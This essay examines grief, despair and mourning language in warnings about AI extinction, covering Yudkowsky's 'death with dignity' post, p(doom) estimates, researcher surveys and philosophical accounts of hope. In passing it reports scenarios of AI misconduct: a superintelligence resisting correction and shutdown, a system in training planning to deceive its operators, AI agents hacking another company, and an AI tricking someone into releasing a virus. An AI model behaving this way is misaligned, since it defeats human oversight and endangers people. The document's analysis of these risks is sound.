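# Grief, despair and mourning language in warnings about AI extinction

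## What grief, despair and mourning language means in warnings about AI

Mourning language applies the words and rituals of bereavement, such as farewells, tombstones and vigils, to humanity or its future. Some people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity describe a deathbed, say goodbye, or advise their listeners on how to meet the end well. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from September 2026, he said the danger is "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath", which he thinks is the most likely outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a 2022 post about death "with dignity". The people who use this language are mostly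 advocates, who publicly warn of AI catastrophe to change what others believe or do. Many are also researchers.

They expect extinction to come from superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, then look at what it does. They do not write its goals by hand, so it can come out of training with aims that nobody chose. Making a system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has shown how to solve it for a system more capable than the people checking it. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. A superintelligence with the wrong aim would therefore have reason to resist correction, and by definition it would outperform the people trying to correct it.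 On this argument, even if the system bears no malice, humanity dies because people are in the way or because the system has another use for what they live on.

Advocates point to small precedents. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Whether AI could go from hacking to killing everyone is much more contested. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared this to building Lego without instructions, because the temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece brings the model down. Heidy Khlaaf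 of the AI Now Institute objected to this kind of prediction because a scientific claim must be possible to disprove.

### Grief, despair, fear and regret

People who accept the argument for extinction can feel different things about it. Fear is about something bad that may or may not happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, described fear in this sense when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that executives and senior researchers pick sensible phrasing for the press, while he hears the same people "express fear". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post. Regret is about the past, usually something one did oneself. An engineer can regret working on a system and still believe that everything will turn out fine.

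Grief is what people feel when they lose someone or something their lives were bound up with. Mourning is what people say and do to mark a loss. A diplomat at a state funeral may mourn without grieving, and many people grieve without telling anyone. Anticipatory grief is grief felt before an expected loss. Despair means giving up on an outcome that one still wants. Someone who no longer cares whether humanity survives is therefore indifferent rather than despairing, and someone who merely thinks survival is unlikely has not necessarily given up on it.

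In *The Structure of Emotions* (1987), the philosopher Robert Gordon distinguished emotions that require uncertainty from those that require taking something as fact. People fear or hope that it will rain only while they do not know whether it will, but they regret that it rained only if they believe it did. Grief seems to belong with regret. A speaker who grieves for humanity talks as though its fate were settled, while one who says she fears for humanity treats its fate as uncertain.

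Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of thinking about human extinction, describes an "existential mood" in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026). This is a public mood that rests on assumed answers to several questions, including whether extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether the probability is rising, whether it could come soon, and whether it is inevitable in the long run. Funeral imagery makes it hard to answer these questions separately. A careful person might think extinction is possible, put its probability at "perhaps a tenth", and deny that it is inevitable. Such imagery is also easily applied to different subjects. The phrase in Torres's title came from a political scientist, who said it around 2017 when Torres asked how he was doing, and he was not talking about AI.

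### Why long odds do not amount to despair

Philosophers who work on hope have given good reasons to doubt that despair follows automatically from a low enough probability of a good outcome. An advocate who announces despair may therefore be saying more than that the probability is low.

On the traditional analysis, to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible but not certain. Adrienne Martin argued in *How We Hope* (2013) that this leaves something out, because two people can have the same desire and the same estimate of the odds but differ in their hopes. Her example is two cancer patients who enter an early trial of a drug. Both badly want to be cured, and both know that their chance of any benefit is below 1%. The slim chance of a cure keeps one of them going, while the other has joined mainly to help future patients and gives his own prospects little thought.

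According to Martin, a hopeful person treats the probability of an outcome as good enough to permit certain thoughts, feelings and plans, and treats her wish for the outcome as a reason to engage in them. Whether a probability is good enough depends on the stakes and the alternatives. A 1% chance may be plenty for a patient with no other treatment left, but it would be a foolish basis for taking out a mortgage. So two advocates could agree that humanity has a 5% chance of surviving superintelligence, and one could organize her working life around that chance while the other resigned and moved to the country. They could not determine from the evidence on AI which of them had reacted correctly.

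Ariel Meirav's *The Nature of Hope* (2009) offers another explanation of such differences. In the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, two prisoners long for freedom and think it barely possible, but only one of them hopes. Meirav attributes the difference to how each man regards the forces outside his control on which the outcome depends. This fits the AI case rather well, because whether anyone builds a dangerous system depends largely on companies and governments. An advocate who thinks those institutions can be persuaded by reason will find hope easier than one who thinks they cannot, even if both assign the same probability to extinction. In *Despair and Hopelessness* (2024), Jack Kwong adds that a person can hope for an outcome without being hopeful that it will come about. Soares seems to be an example. He believes extinction is the most likely result, but he has co-written a book meant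 to prevent it, which suggests that he has not given up.

Despair can still be rational at some levels of risk. Effort spent on a very slim chance of survival takes away from other things, such as time with one's children, and at some point a sensible person may decide that the chance no longer justifies the effort. That decision depends on her values as well as her forecast. An advocate who says "there is no hope" is therefore usually telling listeners both how likely she thinks survival is and what she has decided to do about it. Listeners can accept her estimate and still decide differently.

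### Grieving before the loss

Clinicians have long thought that people can grieve for something they have not yet lost. In a 1944 paper on acute grief, the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann described this reaction in families whose sons and husbands had gone to war. The threat of a death was enough to set off the whole course of grief. Lindemann reported one soldier who came home to find that his wife no longer loved him and wanted a divorce, because she had already grieved for him and let him go.

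Philosophers disagree about the object of grief, and the answer affects whether people can grieve before a death. Michael Cholbi, in *Grief: A Philosophical Guide* (2022), holds that people grieve for those in whom they have invested their practical identities, the commitments and concerns by which they understand who they are. In his view, the object of grief is the relationship with the dead person, which the death has transformed. This explains why fans grieve for a singer they never met. It also allows for anticipatory grief, although this is an inference from his view. When a doctor tells a man that his wife has six months to live, the marriage changes immediately. The man has already lost the future they expected, such as retiring to the coast, and can grieve for it while she is still alive.

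Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) suggests that most people have a relationship with humanity. Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second version, nobody dies early, but humans become infertile and the last generation grows old. He conjectured that in either world people would lose confidence in much of what they now do. Cancer research would seem pointless, and so perhaps would writing novels or having political ideals. If he is right, people's present projects depend heavily on strangers who do not exist yet, and in some respects the arrival of those strangers matters more to people than their own survival. In that case, people can invest their identity in humanity's future and grieve its loss.

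Unlike an ordinary death, human extinction would leave no one to mourn afterward, so anyone who wants to mourn humanity has to do it in advance. This partly justifies mourning language, because a listener cannot fairly tell the advocate to wait until the loss has happened.

Scheffler stipulates that his characters know what is coming, but nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction. The case for grief weakens as the probability falls. A woman who learns there is a 10% chance that her brother has a fatal illness will be frightened. Her friends would worry about her if she began writing his eulogy then, though they might help her write it if the chance were 95%.

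Even a modest probability of extinction causes a narrower loss. A father who believes in a 10% risk can no longer take it for granted that his daughter will grow old. He has lost that confidence whatever happens later, and it is reasonable for him to grieve for it. But he has lost a sense of security, while his daughter and everyone else are still alive. Much mourning language about AI fails to distinguish between losing that security and losing the people themselves. The example of the soldier's wife shows what can go wrong when someone finishes grieving for a person who then comes home.

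### How sure the speakers are

Whether grief is fitting may depend on the odds of catastrophe, so the speakers' own estimates matter. A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is half-jokingly called their p(doom). These estimates range from almost zero to almost one.

Yudkowsky gives the highest estimate, above 95%, which amounts to claiming that extinction by AI is almost certain, either outright or if superintelligence is built. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that both men spoke in a series of video interviews released by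 the nonprofit Palisade Research in 2026, and that Palisade concedes the interviewees are not a representative sample.

The best-known estimates are much lower than Yudkowsky's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", as NDTV reported in *Will AI End Humanity?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That may not be a higher estimate of extinction than Hinton's, since "doom", as Axios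 observed, covers several different catastrophes, and things could go very badly without humans going extinct.

The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's is for ten years. If a 10% risk recurred every decade, which he does not claim, the chance of getting through seven decades would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, and the total risk would be about 52%. Two people who estimate 10% and 50% for different periods may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

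Individual advocates are a poor guide to the views of the wider field. The newest large source on those views is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

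The median had been 5% the year before, in the round that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how that round framed the extinction question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. He also put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are likely echoing their training data, including published polls. Someone who asks a chatbot how worried to be could easily conclude that researchers agree when they don't.

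The AI Impacts question counts permanent disempowerment along with extinction, so a respondent's figure for extinction alone can only be the same or lower. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents. Nobody can calculate a frequency from past cases either, because there is no record of extinctions by AI. Still, the median respondent thinks humanity is nine times as likely to avoid this catastrophe as to suffer it. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results do not conflict, because the samples and methods differ and a person can think disaster is a real possibility without it being their main concern.

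### The missing "if"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. It leaves open whether anyone will. Yudkowsky gave two conditions in a 2023 essay for *Time*, where he wrote that everyone on Earth would most likely die if someone built a superhumanly smart AI and did so "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, also gave two. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and that in that event "most people could die."

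An unconditional claim states how likely extinction is, all things considered. To get from one kind of claim to the other, a speaker needs the chance that superintelligence gets built. Suppose that she is 95% sure that it would kill everyone, and suppose, purely for illustration, that she gives 60% to its being built. Then:

P(extinction by AI) = P(extinction, if built) × P(built) = 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

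Her overall figure is 57%, which assumes that AI short of superintelligence would not cause extinction. If she gave that kind of extinction a 1% chance in the worlds where nobody builds superintelligence, it would add 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4 percentage points.

The overall probability of extinction depends heavily on the second factor, the chance that superintelligence is built. Someone who shares her 95% but thinks governments will probably stop the project, and so gives only a 20% chance of its being built, arrives at 19%. That is inside Hinton's range and very near the mean in the AI Impacts survey. A product of two probabilities cannot exceed either of them, so anyone who puts the unconditional probability of extinction by superintelligence above 95% must also be more than 95% sure that somebody will build it. That is a forecast about politics and business, which expertise in alignment does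 not settle.

Public discussion often drops the conditions attached to risk estimates. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also asked about a world with AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the result with its condition, which many retellings would omit. In a more recent case, the summary in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) states that Hubinger's estimate applies "without proper safeguards" and that current risks are low. The headline omits both qualifications, and the Los Angeles Times reported the estimate without the condition. Readers of the two outlets could reasonably disagree about what he had claimed.

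Adding even one word to a survey question may change the answers. The organizers of a public event at Harvard added "unimpeded" in parentheses to the AI Impacts question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap the extra word explains.

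A missing condition is harder to restore in mourning language than in a news report. A journalist who forgot the condition can add it in the next edition, and the sentence will still make sense. Adding one to a farewell or a vigil changes what it is. "Goodbye, if the companies go ahead and the governments fail to stop them" is a warning, and a vigil for people who will die only if a treaty fails is a demonstration in favor of the treaty. Bereaved people don't speak in conditionals, because the death has already happened. An advocate who borrows their words therefore keeps the 0.95 from the calculation but treats the 0.60 chance that the condition is met as 1, often without meaning to, and often while campaigning to reduce that chance. If the campaign halved it, her own estimate of the risk would fall from 57% to 28.5%, which her listeners could not work out from a eulogy.

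## "Death with dignity": how the framing works

The phrase "death with dignity" spread among people who worry about AI after Yudkowsky used it in a post on April 1, 2022, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was unattainable, he argued, people should help humanity die "with slightly more dignity". The post treated the arrival of a lethal system as settled, while the title of his later book makes it conditional with an "if".

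### From a hopeless forecast to a new goal

Yudkowsky was pessimistic partly because of the state of the science. He imagined a researcher at Google DeepMind using Chris Olah's methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks. The researcher notices signs that a system in training may be planning to deceive its operators, and management asks what to do. Nobody knows, because spotting such a plan does not show how to build a system without one. The managers carry on, since the signs might be misleading and other companies are close behind.

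The rest of Yudkowsky's pessimism was about competition. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both listened and stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This claim, to which he gave little more than a sentence, turns his conditional warning into a prediction. It is probably the easier part of his argument to doubt.

Few people who accept the forecast can stay motivated for years. Yudkowsky pictured humanity's chance of survival as a logistic curve, which looks like a flattened S. A little progress raises the chance a lot in the middle of the curve but hardly at all at the bottom, where a project that doubles the chance of survival only takes it, in his words, "from 0% to 0%". One reader of the post listed three possible responses. People could change their psychology so that terrible odds no longer discourage them, but hardly anyone manages this.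 They could persuade themselves that their plan will probably work, but then the false belief affects everything they infer from it. The third option is to change their goal.

Yudkowsky changed the goal to dying with dignity. In his sense, a civilization has dignity to the extent that it seriously tries to survive. He wrote that humanity's "tombstone" would look better if someone had heroically warned the managers and they had gone ahead for reasonable-sounding reasons than if nobody had warned them. He judged MIRI the same way. He was sad that its work had failed but did not regret the attempt, because without it people would have faced the end wondering whether alignment might have been easy.

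Yudkowsky's appeal to dignity also had a practical purpose, which he called the "real subtext". He might be wrong about something fundamental, and if an unexpected opportunity then turned up, only a civilization with capable research teams and honest discussion could use it. The work that makes for a dignified death therefore also makes survival more likely. He immediately warned readers not to get their hopes up. In terms of Martin's account of hope, he let the slim chance of survival guide his plans but not his feelings. This attitude is gloomier than hope, but it is not despair in the sense of giving up.

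### The rules of conduct

Most of the post consists of questions from an imagined reader and Yudkowsky's answers. The reader first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky replies, since that wouldn't improve anyone's chances. He does admit he is working less hard than before. He partly burned himself out when he thought humanity's chances were around 50%, and he feels he can now be a little kind to himself.

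The reader then proposes a clever scheme and wants to act as if it will work, because everyone is dead if it doesn't. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason like this seldom stop at one convenient assumption. Suppose someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8%, and her plan may do harm in the other 99.2% of cases. He added that plans in an untested field turn out worse than they look, and that a plan that seems 40% likely to succeed therefore has no real chance. Readers who took this literally would abandon almost every proposal in alignment research, including some that might provide the preparation he wanted.

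Yudkowsky also ruled out unethical schemes. He argued that people who think they should rob a bank for a good cause overlook ordinary consequences, such as getting caught and making everyone less trusting. He also argued that wrongdoing achieves nothing when the world is going to end anyway: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." That second argument works only on people who share his forecast, not on someone who believes an act of sabotage has a good chance of saving humanity. Only the argument about consequences could stop her, and she may be the kind of person who, by his own account, is bad at seeing them.

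Under this framing, a dignified speaker calmly tells everyone that they are going to die. People can have a breakdown in private or with a trusted friend, but they should not run through the streets wailing, because that would make others associate the belief with people who "can't control their emotions". They should not tell comforting lies either. If good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate when it matters.

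Yudkowsky accepted that frank talk might drive some listeners to desperation. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and that this had worked no better than the other things he had tried. In his view, there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt, and any worlds that did survive would be ones where people had talked openly. His reply addresses the damage that panicking people could do to plans, but not the harm to the people themselves.

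The last question in the post is whether all of it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answered "Why, of course!" and suggested that readers who would be happier believing that should go ahead, although he had just told them never to reassure people with falsehoods.

### What Yudkowsky meant seriously

Many readers could not tell how much of the post to believe. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares had both read and endorsed. He identified two jokes, the title's presentation of death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy and the answer about April Fools' Day. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual colloquial style, so "0%" meant a very low number.

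Bensinger then corrected several things that readers might have inferred about MIRI. The organization had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Its research leaders mostly thought that humanity's chances were very low, but not everyone on the research team put them below 5%. In a survey Bensinger had run a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded put the probability of a disastrous outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five gave humanity at least a 30% chance. Bensinger acknowledged that so small a sample might be skewed in either direction, but the responses show that when Yudkowsky wrote "we", he was including colleagues who were far more hopeful than he was.

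Some people in the field felt abandoned, since Yudkowsky seemed to think their research would fail too and had not told them what to do instead. Bensinger objected to holding gloomy forecasts to a stricter standard than cheerful ones, and in the same exchange he suggested work that did not require thinking in terms of "death with dignity". Researchers could try new approaches to alignment, work through their major disagreements, or build teams skilled enough to exploit a breakthrough if one came.

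### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. He measured it by humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of surviving and the chance of not surviving. If p is the probability of survival, then in base 2:

dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

One unit is a bit, and a project earns one bit by doubling the odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Dignity in bits |
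|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.61 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 66.7% | 2 to 1 | 1 |

Going from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 66.7%, though the first raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point and the second by 16.7. The measure therefore shows progress even when the probability hardly changes. Small contributions could also add up, since ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but he expected only a handful.

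The phrase "from 0% to 0%" makes sense only as a joke about rounding. If the chance of survival were exactly zero, the log odds would be minus infinity and no number of doublings would raise it.

A reader of the post raised a more serious objection. Suppose that people can choose between a policy which gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival for certain and a gamble which is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or at 1%. The gamble gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. Its average log odds, however, are:

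½ × (−9.96) + ½ × (−6.63) ≈ −8.30

The certain 0.5% chance of survival scores −7.64, which is higher than the gamble's score. Someone who maximizes expected log odds would therefore choose the certain 0.5%, even though humanity is more likely to die under that policy. She would even prefer a certain 0.32% to the gamble.

She would also have a reason to avoid learning things. Suppose that humanity's chance is 0.55%, and that a study could reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. The score is −7.50 before the study and will average −8.30 after it. The study lowers her expected dignity by 0.8 bits even if it doesn't change humanity's prospects. That would be strange, because Yudkowsky defined dignity partly as a commitment to finding out what is true.

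Another participant defended the measure by comparing it to betting. A gambler who stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money gains 2% on average, but if she does this ten times in a row, she has about a 0.12% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. A gambler who expects many more bets does better to stake a fraction of her money each time and aim for steady proportional growth. Similarly, people at the bottom of the logistic curve could pursue log odds in the short run, because they expect more chances to multiply their odds, while still caring about the absolute probability in the long run. The objector was not fully persuaded, replying that if people really expected their odds to keep improving, they should already be more optimistic.

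The post's argument does not depend on using the formula as a decision rule. When the effects of two plans are certain, log odds and probability always rank them in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. The rankings can differ only when someone averages over uncertain results, and then probability is the better guide. Yudkowsky's rules against lying and desperate schemes do not depend on averaging log odds either. His account of his own effort even fits probability better than log odds. He worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was near 50%, because the curve of probability against log odds is steeper there. Doubling the odds always adds one bit, but it saves far more lives on average when the chance of survival is in the middle of the range.

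As a measure, the formula can show a discouraged researcher that her work has achieved something, but she shouldn't use it to choose between risky plans, or between another year of research and a year with her family.

### "Play to your outs"

In the most popular comment under the post, which began with an obscenity, a reader objected that trying to help humanity die with dignity is, "on an emotional level", the same as giving up. The reader did not dispute the odds, but doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they actually wanted. If humanity survived, the reader also did not want to look back on having adopted that goal. One of Yudkowsky's co-workers replied that people who refuse to think about defeat may lose touch with reality, while people who think about it constantly may lose their motivation.

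In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, who works on risks from AI, proposed replacing "death with dignity" with "play to your outs", a phrase from card games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game (her "outs"), however unlikely they are to turn up, and plays so as to be ready for them. Trying to limit the damage instead usually means losing slowly. Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy and that only the mindset differed. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the top results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and who may be at peace but have stopped fighting to survive.

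Readers of Ladish's post also found problems with his metaphor. A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone who plays to the only out she can see may ruin several she has not noticed. One reader worried about a hundred people doing this separately and getting in each other's way. Another pointed out that in a card game the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player should take any out she has. Outside games, the suffering a measure causes also matters. Improving humanity's chances by 2 percentage points might justify a drastic measure that causes a great deal of suffering, while improving them by 0.02 points might not.

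The most worrying possibility is that a few readers would take the slogan as permission for violence. It is much easier to design a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so the harm from a few such readers could outweigh the good done by many others. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to execute them badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This is not very reassuring, since the cult killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. He argued more convincingly that too few people were trying to find good plans. He added that he had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

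Other readers found the original post energizing. One wrote that it had helped convince them that the experts had no solution, and that they would now try to solve alignment themselves. Asked about their plans, they said they would set aside four days to see whether they could make progress. Another reader decided to "somewhat radically re-orient" their life. The framing therefore does not demoralize everyone, but these comments don't establish how it affects a typical reader. People who lose heart are less likely to comment, and those who announce a plan on the day they read a post may not stick to it for even a month.

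Dignity was also defended as a practical test. When two plans both appear to leave humanity with no chance, comparing their odds of success doesn't help people choose, but they may still be able to tell which plan is saner and more careful. One participant compared this to tidying up a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are. Dignity seems better suited than outs to restraining people, but less suited to getting them to work. A commenter on Ladish's post thought that both had a place. This person had gone through a period of "mourning and acceptance" in 2017 and considered it important, but did not think it was the right mood for an ordinary working day.

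### The phrase at Secular Solstice

Many LessWrong readers attend Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches. In one speech, *Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander, the speaker says that many people began talking about death with dignity that year, which suggests 2022. The speaker is presumably the writer Scott Alexander, since he quotes the other two. He told the audience that he hated the framing and officially agreed with researchers who thought humanity's chances were "actually pretty good". But on the darkest night of the year, he found that the phrase cleared the mind.

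He then turned to an actual death, that of Hal Finney, a programmer with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body. By 2013 Finney was almost completely paralyzed, and took food and air through tubes. He was still writing software with an eye tracker, at perhaps a fiftieth of his old speed, and described his life as very satisfying. He died in August 2014, and a company froze his body in the hope of one day reviving him. Prediction markets put the chance of revival at 6%.

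For Alexander, despair is an error of reasoning as well as a moral failing. A person who learns that she has a few years to live should change her beliefs by the right amount. She is in denial if she changes nothing, but she has gone too far if she concludes that the rest of her life is worthless, because she will still wake up tomorrow with a day to fill. This is a good argument against giving in to despair, but the comparison with Finney is limited because he had a diagnosis, while humanity has conflicting forecasts, and Alexander himself favored the more hopeful ones. He dealt with this by confining the mood to one evening and telling the audience that he would agree with the optimists again in the morning.

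Speyer, another Solstice speaker, was less sure what to make of the phrase. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* began with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably bad. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a tiny probability multiplied by a huge harm can still seem to justify paying. Speyer observed that the same reasoning applies to tiny chances of something wonderful. If humanity's chance of survival is so small that people need logarithms to track it, then working for a glorious future looks like paying the mugger.

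Speyer doubted that the chance was so small, because even a person whose best model of AI gives almost no hope should allow for the model being wrong. He suggested that the trouble might be emotional. Computers round a number down to zero when it is too small to store, and people may do something similar with small hopes. If so, counting in bits stops a person from feeling that a small chance is no chance. Speyer read out part of Yudkowsky's post, changing "0%" to "approximately 0%" in the passage on doubling. He offered it to the audience as "an option" and said he did not know how far he agreed with it.

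### From farewell to campaign

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the danger was not mainly a problem of getting people to listen, but two years later his organization had put most of its hope in persuading them. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI had become even less hopeful about technical solutions. But the public and policymakers had reacted better than it expected to Yudkowsky's interviews and his essay in *Time*, and it considered the situation a little less bleak than it had a year earlier.

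The new strategy kept the rule about plain speech. Advisers had told MIRI's communications staff to be more diplomatic and avoid seeming weird. The staff declined, partly because other organizations were already making the diplomatic case, and partly because they thought audiences could tell when they were being manipulated. They also thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise die. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described this as a bet that the public was tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case without hedging. MIRI acknowledged that its bluntness might lead to fewer invitations in the short term. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

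The forecast in the 2024 message is as frightening as the one in the 2022 post, in which the companies will destroy the world even if some of them stop. But a politician who hears the 2024 message also learns that she can help to prevent this, and roughly how. MIRI also stated that it would be tragic if humanity never built superintelligence, so it was asking for a delay until people know how to build it safely.

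Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out of this campaign the following year. Despite its blunt title, the book's closing chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope", and MIRI published a draft treaty among the book's online resources. In Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, the reviewers thought that chapter seemed more optimistic about delaying superintelligence than they were. Huntington (2026), a physician who reviewed the book for a medical journal, wrote that its tone "is not shrill". Neither review describes the book as a farewell, though two reviews do not establish how most readers took it.

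### Staying sane without drama

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay that appeared around December 2025, Yudkowsky still wrote of the end of the world as visibly approaching, and he described how he copes with it. When journalists ask, he tells them that he has "a great distaste for drama" and remembers that "it's not about me".

Yudkowsky's distaste for drama comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he does not want to write himself as one. He also objects to people making the danger about themselves. He described someone who, long before modern AI, believed he was close to building a dangerous system. After talking to Yudkowsky, this person began to agonize over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this person had simply found a new way to be the main character. He made the same complaint about Robert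 Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later told President Truman of his remorse. Yudkowsky thinks Truman was right to be angry, because Oppenheimer was making nuclear weapons a story about his own feelings.

His last method is to decide to stay sane. He believes that people often behave badly under stress because they expect to, so he refuses to plan on breaking down. He acknowledges that not all suffering works this way, since touching a hot stove hurts whatever a person expects, and someone whose brain chemistry has gone wrong may need medication. But he calls doing crazy things because the world is ending a "skill issue", meaning that people could in principle learn to avoid it.

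This essay keeps the 2022 rule against public wailing but gives a different reason for it. In 2022 he wanted people to control themselves because hysterics would discredit the cause. By 2025 he also thought they were focusing on the wrong thing. That criticism applies to part of his own earlier framing. He had told readers that anyone who helps humanity die with one more dignity point personally dies with a hundred, and keeping that score makes the end of the world partly about oneself.

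Yudkowsky expected his methods to work for almost nobody else. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction and said this kind of advice had helped. Others thought the essay left out the difficult part, since someone who has always found meaning in leaving a mark on the world may stay calm and still have no idea what to do once she believes the world will end. One commenter suggested a minimal plan, "Stay still, die quietly", for people to follow until they thought of something better. A critic answered that staying sane takes more than avoiding theatrics, and asked Yudkowsky whether he was still working toward a good outcome and, if so, what his plan was.

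## Researchers who show grief or dread in public

Yudkowsky refuses to perform distress, but several well-known researchers who share some of his fears have described their feelings in public. Most were alarmed and wanted something done, though journalists have often presented them as despairing or remorseful. Among the best-known cases, only Douglas Hofstadter's comes close to mourning, and his grief was not mainly about human extinction.

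### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. On May 31, 2023, the BBC published an interview with him under a headline about an AI "godfather" who felt "lost" over his life's work. He had signed a statement that same week that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

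Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, quoted Bengio as saying in the interview that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the field, and "You could say I feel lost." He immediately added that "you have to keep going" and encourage others to think about the problem. He wanted governments to register and audit companies that build powerful AI, as they do with makers of aircraft and medicines, and he wanted people close to these systems to have ethical training and a kind of certification. He compared AI to climate change, where people have already put a lot of carbon in the atmosphere but can still decide what to do next. Pringle reported no estimate from Bengio of the probability of extinction.

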